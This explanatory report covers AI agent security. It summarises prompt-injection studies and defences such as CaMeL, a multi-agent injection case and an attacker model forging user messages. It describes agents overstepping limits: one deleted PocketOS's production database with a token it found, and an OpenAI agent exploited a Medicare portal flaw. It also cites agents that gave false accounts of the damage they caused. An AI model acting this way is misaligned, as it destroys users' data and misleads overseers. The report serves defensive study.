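| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, auto mode (automated check) | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% each |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review (automated check) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The permission mode cut successful attacks on OpenAI's model by more than two-thirds. Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack without the automated check, so this test can't measure how much the check adds.

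Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and the test has other limits. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the table. It used its own connection to the browser, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published. The zeros come from only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Runs of one scenario are close to being the same test repeated, so the results only support an upper limit of about 4% on the true success rate, with 95% confidence. If all 720 attempts were independent, that limit would be about 0.4%.

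### Making the model resist

Developers can defend against injection by training the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, or by filtering those instructions out before the model reads them. They can also have the harness mark untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues observe in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that these methods generally depend on learned behaviour and so give no firm guarantee.

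Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, looked for where such methods fail. They produced 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed by one clause. One version claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act, for example under company policy. The other made an ordinary request or mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. Two classifiers from Meta could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test is a little unfair, because nothing in an email can establish whether such a claim is true. Still, EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way, by looking like office correspondence.

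Training had side effects too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original model sent a reply to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign replied to 88%. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 injections written by people, but when told to flag suspicious content, SecAlign flagged only 55% of these injections, while the original flagged 90%. SecAlign may have learned to disregard the familiar signs of an attack without learning whose permission it needed. The comparison used only one base model, with 70 billion parameters, and the Trajectory Labs results suggest that companies can now do much better against familiar kinds of attack.

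### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Another approach is to assume that some attacks will deceive the model and design the surrounding software to limit what those attacks can achieve. The simplest form is least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches in a simulated network control room, where an agent read tickets, alerts and logs and could change equipment settings. Some of the text contained false claims that a manager had approved a change. The study tested each of three small models against 80 attacks.

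| Defence | Attacks that led to an unsafe action |
| --- | --- |
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% |
| Repeated safety reminders | 21.7% |
| Marking of untrusted text | 18.3% |
| A second model call that judged the action | 10.0% |
| A ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% |
| A check against the approval records | 0% |

The ban also stopped every legitimate change, which would leave the agent unable to do that part of the job, while the check let them all through. Before any major change, the check looked up the device, the change and the permitted time in a separate approvals system, so a false claim in a ticket had no effect. The check would fail if an attacker could alter those records. A larger model would probably have resisted more of the attacks on its own, but it would still have had to judge from the ticket whether the approval was genuine.

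Many tasks have no approval record to consult. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is meant for a wider range of work. It develops an earlier proposal by Willison to divide an agent between two models. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain how it works, and their account can be followed through a request to find the notes of a meeting and send a summary to a colleague:

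1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the notes without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call, it checks a policy, such as a rule that private data may go only to people entitled to read it.

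Instructions hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but they cannot add a step, because the privileged model finished the program before the agent opened the notes. They might still corrupt the data the program uses. For instance, if the program took the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker could substitute another, so CaMeL also needs the policy check. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used test, while completing a comparable share of the tasks.

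That comparison probably understates CaMeL's drawbacks. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or its permissions. Real work often requires such changes, for example when a program needs a missing library or an online service has changed. Somebody fixing a bug can't list beforehand every file they will need to open. CaMeL's program can choose between branches it already contains, but it can't add a new branch based on what it reads. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an emailed request for a travel refund that says the head of department has approved it. An agent that lets no outside text affect its actions must ignore the approval even when it is real.

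Xiang and colleagues propose letting agents change their plans if a second model approves each change. To make that model harder to deceive, they would show it only short, structured descriptions of the change, never raw text from outside. Some decisions still need a person. For example, a web page may recommend installing a package to fix a fault, and people also misjudge whether such advice is sound or an attack.

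CaMeL also gives less protection when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, linked three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, a database reader and a message sender. They planted an instruction in the database and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents correctly handled the planted text as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent had worked to its specification, but untrusted data became an instruction when it passed from one agent to another.

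One remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a set of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks under the stricter design, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no agent can be safe from every attack of this kind and still do everything its users legitimately want. Their proof imagines two situations. In the first, the head of department really has approved the refund. In the second, an attacker has forged a message with the same wording, and the agent has no means of checking it. The agent has identical evidence in both, so it must pay the refund with the same probability, p, in both:

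- Chance of refusing the genuine request: 1 − p
- Chance of carrying out the attack: p

The two errors always add up to 1, so making the agent more cautious lowers one only by raising the other. The proof is sound, but its importance in practice depends on how often an agent faces a claim it can't check. An approval record, or a cryptographic signature from the sender, lets the agent tell the two situations apart, so the proof no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but they expect claims that nobody can check to become more common as agents take on longer tasks with less supervision, which is plausible but remains a forecast.

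They also tested how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. One model wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revised each email that failed. The assistant's user had authorised it to read messages but not to send any. Given three separate runs of up to 15 emails, the attacking model got the assistant to send a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Its first email succeeded in 61% of cases. The business emails from the paired collection, which nobody had tuned against the assistant, succeeded in only 0.67%. The attacking model's most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. Its best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 93%.

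Differences in the attacks, models and scoring can explain why these figures are higher than Trajectory Labs' zeros. Trajectory Labs used fixed attacks against newer models and counted only serious, irreversible harm. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave the attacker up to 45 tries and a copy of the assistant's standing instructions, and counted any email sent, even one that only confirmed receipt of a document. The low rates are good evidence that the newest models resist attacks prepared in advance for a different model. They are much weaker evidence that these models resist an attacker who can watch a particular system respond and keep adjusting, so it would be unwise to connect an agent to valuable data based on these rates alone.

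Some of the remaining errors occur without an attacker. In another of their experiments, a colleague's message combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised request to email an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside emails needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. That instruction protects the user only if the model follows it, whereas a harness could apply the same rule to every outgoing email, whatever the model had read.

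## Permissions, credentials and actions that cannot be undone

An agent with enough access can do serious damage even when no attacker is involved. One coding agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also shorthand for the user's home directory, where most personal files are kept. Because the agent did not mark the character as part of a name, the command deleted the whole directory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects this and 289 other public reports of agents mishandling files. People make mistakes like this too. The damage from an agent's mistake depends on what the agent can reach and whether anyone can reverse what it did.

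### How access turns a slip into a loss

Coding agents often run on a developer's computer and inherit the developer's access. A developer may have permission to change dozens of systems, but works with only a few in a day and usually knows which ones matter. An agent with the same access may run hundreds of commands in one session, with no information about those systems beyond what it has read.

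An agent's access often extends beyond the computer it runs on. Online services use credentials, such as passwords and tokens, to check that the sender of a request is entitled to make it. A token is a string of characters that a program sends with each request. Developers often leave tokens in files for their scripts to use, and an agent that can read those files can use the tokens too. The request looks the same to the service whether a person, a script or an agent sends it.

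Many services also accept the same command in two ways. People use a web page, which can ask them to confirm a deletion. Programs use an application programming interface (API), which usually carries out a request at once, on the assumption that a programmer decided beforehand what the script should do. An agent uses the API but chooses its requests as it goes, so nobody has decided on them beforehand. It also works so fast that a wrong request can take effect before a person watching has finished reading it.

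The main defence is least privilege. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, applies it to the resources an agent can reach, the operations it can perform and how long its access lasts. A scoped credential works only for certain resources, such as one database, or certain operations, such as reading. A short-lived credential expires, ideally when the job ends, so a copy left in a file soon stops working.

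Developers also try out changes in staging, a copy of the service that they keep separate from production, the live version customers use. The separation protects customers only if a mistake in staging can't reach production through a shared credential or storage.

An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state soon enough for it to matter. A service can make deletion reversible by keeping deleted data for a few days, and its customers can keep backups where the delete command can't reach them. Disclosure is harder to reverse because a company can't take back a document that a stranger has read, although it can cancel a leaked password.

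### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. It kept its data with a cloud provider, Railway. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its production database. The fullest accounts come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and from Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Each had a company to defend, and they disagree about tokens and backups, but together they give this sequence:

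1. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it came across a credential that did not match.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
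4. It used the token to send Railway's API a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and the API deleted it immediately. Crane says this took nine seconds.
5. The volume's backups disappeared from PocketOS's account at the same time.
6. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, so PocketOS went back to a backup that was three months old.
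7. Railway later recovered the database, and PocketOS got its data back.

The recovery came too late to prevent harm. On Saturday morning, the day after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. It also listed the rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, although Crane treats it as a confession. The model composed it afterwards and can write a fluent apology for almost anything. The rule it quoted was also narrower than Crane suggests. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless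 the user asked for them, and did not mention cloud storage.

### Who could have prevented it

Several barriers failed, and they belonged to different parties.

| Barrier | Responsible party | Crane's account | Railway's account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions against unrequested destruction | Agent and its makers | The agent broke explicit rules, and Cursor advertises protection against this | The agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else |
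| Keeping the token away from the agent | PocketOS | PocketOS would not have stored the token had it known the token's powers | The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine |
| A narrow token | PocketOS and Railway | Railway's tokens can't be narrowed, and nothing warned of this | Narrower tokens existed, but the sign-up steps did not make the choice obvious |
| A delay before deletion | Railway | The API asked for no confirmation | The web dashboard delayed deletion for 48 hours, but the API did not |
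| Backups out of reach | Railway and PocketOS | Railway kept the backups in the volume they were meant to protect | Railway also keeps off-site backups, and the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable |

The two sides contradict each other most directly about tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project and environment, and says PocketOS's token had the widest scope. Crane says every token has full powers. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens work in fewer places, but the only way Abdelwahab describes to limit the kind of operation is a separate login system for outside apps. A token created to change production domains might therefore still have been able to delete production storage. A token limited to staging would have protected the database, but it could not have done the job PocketOS created its token for.

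Crane puts almost none of the blame on PocketOS, but the company deserves some. It left a working token where an agent could read it, and it had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, as Crane acknowledges. Still, a customer who creates a token to manage domains has little reason to suspect that it can delete a database.

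Railway's failure to delay deletions made through its API seems the most serious, because the company had already decided that deletions needed a delay and had built one into the dashboard. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well. These delays protect customers whatever the caller's reason for deleting something. Abdelwahab writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" with Railway's newer connection for AI tools, because it offers only predefined tools. That claim is harder to accept, since an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, although the connection's short-lived tokens and choice of projects should limit the damage.

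### What 290 reports of damaged files show

PocketOS lost data on a provider's servers. Zhong and colleagues studied the more common setting, in which an agent works on the user's own files. Their 290 reports of destructive actions date from February 2024 to March 2026 and exclude duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the action. Of the 290, 205 came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 products, most often Claude Code (97 reports), OpenAI's Codex (61) and Cursor (37).

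The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They worked through 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

Among the incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42%, the harm went beyond the agent's working folder. Of the reports that recorded whether the user could recover, 40% described a permanent loss of some or all of the data. Where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% gave a false account of what had happened.

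Zhong and colleagues traced the causes to the model, the harness and the user, and many reports had more than one.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model: wrong action | 130 | Deleting files when the user asked it to archive them |
| Model: instructions not followed | 56 | Losing an instruction when the harness shortened a long session |
| Model: prompt injection | 21 | Obeying commands hidden in a web page |
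| Harness: guardrail failure | 147 | Reading a forbidden file through a different command |
| Harness: rigid policy | 130 | Allowing every change inside the project folder |
| User: automatic approval | 80 | Switching off all requests for permission |
| User: uninformative request | 31 | Approving a routine-looking script with harmful code inside |

The harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and the user to 105. The harness count may be higher than the model count partly because of where the reports came from. People usually report a fault on GitHub because they want the product fixed, and many of the 83 weaknesses were probably harness gaps that had not yet hurt anyone.

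The reports explain well why guardrails fail. Many harnesses check the text of a command, but different commands can have the same effect. A filter that blocks the standard delete command doesn't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file. Some harnesses run commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, but a sandbox can also block legitimate work, which leads users to turn it off. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

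These figures don't show how often agents damage files, because the reports of the 158 incidents don't include the number of sessions that ended without harm. The 97 reports about Claude Code also don't show that it is more dangerous than Cursor, since it may have more users, or users who are more likely to post on GitHub.

The sample is also skewed in both directions. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, which makes the typical case look worse than it is. But they can't report damage they haven't noticed, so the finding that 83% of users noticed the harm immediately is especially unreliable.

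### A filesystem that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues propose moving the protection into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that handles every read and write of a file. It can control what happens to a file whichever command the agent uses. Their version, YoloFS, takes its name from "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without asking for approval. It works in three ways:

- It holds the agent's changes in a separate area. The agent works as if the changes were real, but the original files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes.
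- It records a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong.
- It asks the user before the agent opens certain files, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret. The user's answer can become a rule for that file or folder, and the agent can't change the rules.

The researchers tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command also destroyed files, such as a code checker that deleted the code. It recognised the danger in one task without YoloFS, and noticed and reversed the damage in eight with YoloFS. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without, and its success rate was about the same.

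These results are promising, but the test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made an unexpected deletion easy to notice. A real session can change thousands of files, and a user who reviews them all at the end may miss an important change.

YoloFS also could not have restored PocketOS's database, because the deletion happened on Railway's servers. It might have prompted Crane for permission before the agent opened the file containing the token, but only if that file was outside the project folder, since in the tests the agent could work inside the folder without permission. Zhong and colleagues suggest that other systems could apply the same principles by showing an agent's effects, making them reversible, and requiring permission for any that can't be reversed. Railway's 48-hour delay is a simple example.

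### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without a credential. The site belongs to Services Australia and publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

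OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards it usually puts on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a flaw in the Medicare portal that let it run commands on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. As in the gym booking, the agent went beyond its task by using a weakness in someone else's server.

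Services Australia confirmed the flaw existed. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept access. OpenAI was responsible for the agent it was reviewing, and it had nearly three months to examine the records before it told anyone in the Australian government.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
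| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email, about 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw |

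The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

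The prime minister's department, PM&C, then led the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures for handling incidents, which suited malicious attacks but not an unfamiliar event like this one. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes two of the measures under consideration: compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time and a new offence of failing to prevent them.

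A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to send the email. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten only the second period, and it may discourage the company from looking for incidents. Better monitoring of agents while they run would shorten the first period.

### What the six security agencies advise

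CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced the six-agency guide on 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion. It wrote the guide with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies divide the risks of AI agents into five categories, with invented examples:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool can then approve payments.
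- Design and configuration risks come from how people set the system up. One customer-service system checks permissions only when it starts, so an attacker can exploit an approval that should have lapsed.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways nobody intended, such as one that disables security updates because its goal is to keep a computer running without a restart.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools, which can pass a false output or a malicious instruction from one to the next.
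- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and their scattered logs make it hard to find out which one caused an error.

The agencies' main advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest that an organisation first consider whether it could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of automating it. If it does use an agent, it should give the agent little access at first and expand that access gradually. Credentials should expire when the job is done, and the system should check the agent's permission at every request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions.

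They also recommend human approval for actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake would cause serious harm, such as deleting important records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. PocketOS's agent had an instruction to ask before running destructive git commands, but the model had to recognise for itself that deleting a volume required the same caution.

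The advice is sensible, but the agencies list dozens of measures without ranking them or giving evidence of how well each works. They also acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where it is unlikely that every task is low-risk. Comparing the main measures with the real cases gives some idea of how useful they are.

| Measure | PocketOS | Damaged files | Medicare portal |
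| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A credential limited to the operations needed | Would have stopped the deletion | Helps only where the agent uses or leaks a credential | No effect, because the agent used no credential |
| A credential that expires after the job | Would have stopped it, if the domain work was finished | Makes leaked credentials less useful | No effect |
| Human approval of deletions, enforced outside the model | Would have stopped it if the person had refused | Helps if the person can tell what the command will do | No effect, because the breach did not depend on deletion |
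| Delayed deletion or rollback | Would have made recovery quick | Restores changed and deleted files, but can't undo leaks | No effect on what the agent had already read |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Would have stopped it if they blocked Railway's API | Could prevent some leaks | Would have stopped it if they blocked the portal |

Any one of several ordinary measures would probably have protected PocketOS, even without a better model. A credential restricted to certain operations looks best because it would have worked without anyone paying attention at the time, although Railway may not have offered one. For damaged files, rollback is the most useful measure, since overwriting and deletion made up 83% of the incidents and attacks.

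The Medicare breach is harder to prevent by controlling permissions. OpenAI could have restricted the agent's internet access, and the agencies list outgoing network connections among the actions that may need human approval. But the agent's task was to research medical spending, so a list of permitted sites might well have included a government portal of Medicare statistics. OpenAI would also have had to limit what the agent could send to the site. Services Australia had not deployed the agent, so it could not restrict the agent's permissions. It could only have found and fixed the flaw first, or kept the portal's server off the public internet. The PM&C reviewers accordingly urge agencies to replace old technology and expose fewer systems online.

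## How people follow or reject an AI system's advice

Decision-support systems have no permission to act at all. A hospital might use one to mark suspicious areas on a scan, for example, and leave the diagnosis to a radiologist. The radiologist can then go wrong in three ways:

- An error of commission means following wrong advice, such as ordering a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it.
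- An error of omission means missing something that the software did not flag, such as a tumour it left unmarked.
- A wrongful rejection means overruling right advice, such as dismissing a marked tumour as a shadow.

Automation bias produces errors of commission and omission, while algorithm aversion leads people to reject correct advice. Measures that reduce one kind of error can increase another. A radiologist who becomes warier of the software will probably reject more of its advice, both wrong and right.

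### What a reviewer adds and takes away

Whether a reviewer helps depends on how accurate the AI is and how well the person can tell its right advice from its wrong advice. For decisions with one right answer, the accuracy of the pair is:

T = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Here p is the AI's accuracy, a is the chance that the person accepts correct advice, and b is the chance that the person corrects wrong advice. If the software flags only some cases, not flagging a case counts as advice that nothing is wrong, so the formula also covers errors of omission.

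Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the person keeps 97% of its right advice and corrects 20% of its wrong advice:

T = 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.873 + 0.020 = 0.893

The AI alone gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. The reviewer corrects 20 of its 100 errors but changes 27 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 893 right. Review makes the result slightly worse, even though this reviewer rarely rejects good advice.

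It would not take much to reverse this. The reviewer would do more good than harm by correcting over 27% of the wrong advice, or by keeping over 97.8% of the right advice. The same reviewer would also improve on a weaker AI, one that was right less than 87% of the time. In general, review raises accuracy only if:

b > p(1 − a) / (1 − p)

This condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who rejects 3% of its right advice spoils about 30 answers in 1,000, which is more than the reviewer could make up for by correcting all 10 of the AI's errors.

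The formula counts every error equally, but some errors are often worse than others. A reviewer who orders several unnecessary scans but catches one missed cancer may be well worth having. Where a person has to make the decision anyway, the right comparison is with that person working without help, rather than with the AI alone. If the person would be right 75% of the time without help, 89.3% is a large improvement. The values of a and b also change with the task, the software and the working conditions, so they are not fixed traits of a person.

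### Wrong advice in medicine

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives direct estimates of a and b. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

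| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings after right suggestions (a) | Right ratings after wrong suggestions (b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but hardly changed the share when it was right. Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The task was demanding because radiologists who rejected a suggestion still had to choose the right rating from several others. The suggestions were also invented, and a real product might make mistakes that are easier or harder to spot.

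Training in AI does not remove automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating a chatbot's output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

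Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. Doctors averaged 85% with unaltered advice and 73% with partly flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the flawed cases must have been about twice that. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether doctors do worse with partly flawed advice than with none.

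In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. That is a fair objection to calling the result automation bias, because nobody in the trial received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The distinction matters less to a hospital deciding whether to deploy a chatbot, since the chatbot's errors would harm patients either way, but it does affect the choice of remedy. If doctors defer to AI in particular, teaching them to distrust it might help, whereas if they defer to any plausible advice, the hospital needs better ways of checking that advice.

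### What the label "AI" changes

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and the others that an AI had, with no other change to the advice. The teachers could work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. The fair mark was 8 in one version, which made the proposal too harsh, and 2 in the other, which made it too lenient.

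| Proposed mark | Fair mark | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "AI" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%, when the mark was harsh, after adjustment for differences between teachers. The difference between the labels could easily be chance when the mark was lenient. Teachers were therefore more willing to let an unfairly low mark stand when they thought a machine had given it. But most of the error also occurred when the mark carried the colleague's name, which largely supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

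The reason for the difference is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of it to teachers' belief that the AI was competent and responsible for its decisions. But they also found that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They asked about these beliefs only after the teachers had marked the work, so some answers may have been justifications for the marks they had given. The effect seemed larger among younger teachers and those most confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

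### An aid that gets steadily worse

In these experiments the quality of the advice did not change much over time. A deployed system can get worse through drift or a software fault, and hospitals may count on doctors to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice such changes in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

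The study describes its 48 participants as physicians, although 37.5% were final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first ten trials, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten, and none in the last ten. In the last ten trials, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something was wrong.

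The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. When p is zero, the formula reduces to T = b, so 58% is also the share of wrong recommendations they corrected. Guessing between normal and abnormal would have produced 50%.

They also did worse than the AI when it was working well, scoring 81% to its 90%. They must therefore have overruled at least 9% of its correct recommendations. So the same group rejected too much good advice and accepted too much bad advice. Telling them to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not have fixed both problems.

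Few participants realised that the AI was now always wrong, although anyone who did could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite of what it recommended. After the experiment, 12.5% mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants' average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

A real system would seldom fail so completely or within 40 cases. A slower or partial decline would probably be harder to notice, though a doctor who uses the same software for months also has more time to learn how it usually performs. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers also watch for malfunctions, because they can compare results across many patients. A hospital might notice that the number of abnormal results has doubled since Monday, when a single doctor would see only one disagreement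 with the software.

### When advice improves decisions

Experiments with planted errors usually include far more errors than a good product would make. Trials that leave the AI's advice unaltered are more encouraging. In a 2026 trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 with instructions to collaborate (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

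| Condition | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as a second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI as a first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors who worked with the AI in either way scored clearly higher than those who used conventional resources. The AI alone scored highest, but its lead over the assisted doctors could be due to chance. The 90% that the trial's abstract gives for the AI alone appears to be a median. Among doctors who used the AI as a second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

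An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant gain. The collaborative set-up may therefore explain the different result, although the doctors and graders also differed. Everett and colleagues say their results suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, because written cases leave out much of what happens with a real patient.

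Other research also finds that AI helps doctors on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites 2026 reviews in which clinicians assisted by language models outperformed unassisted clinicians on several measures of diagnosis, though it warns that favourable results may be more likely to be published. However, a person and an AI together rarely beat the better of the two working alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which they did so less often than people had expected.

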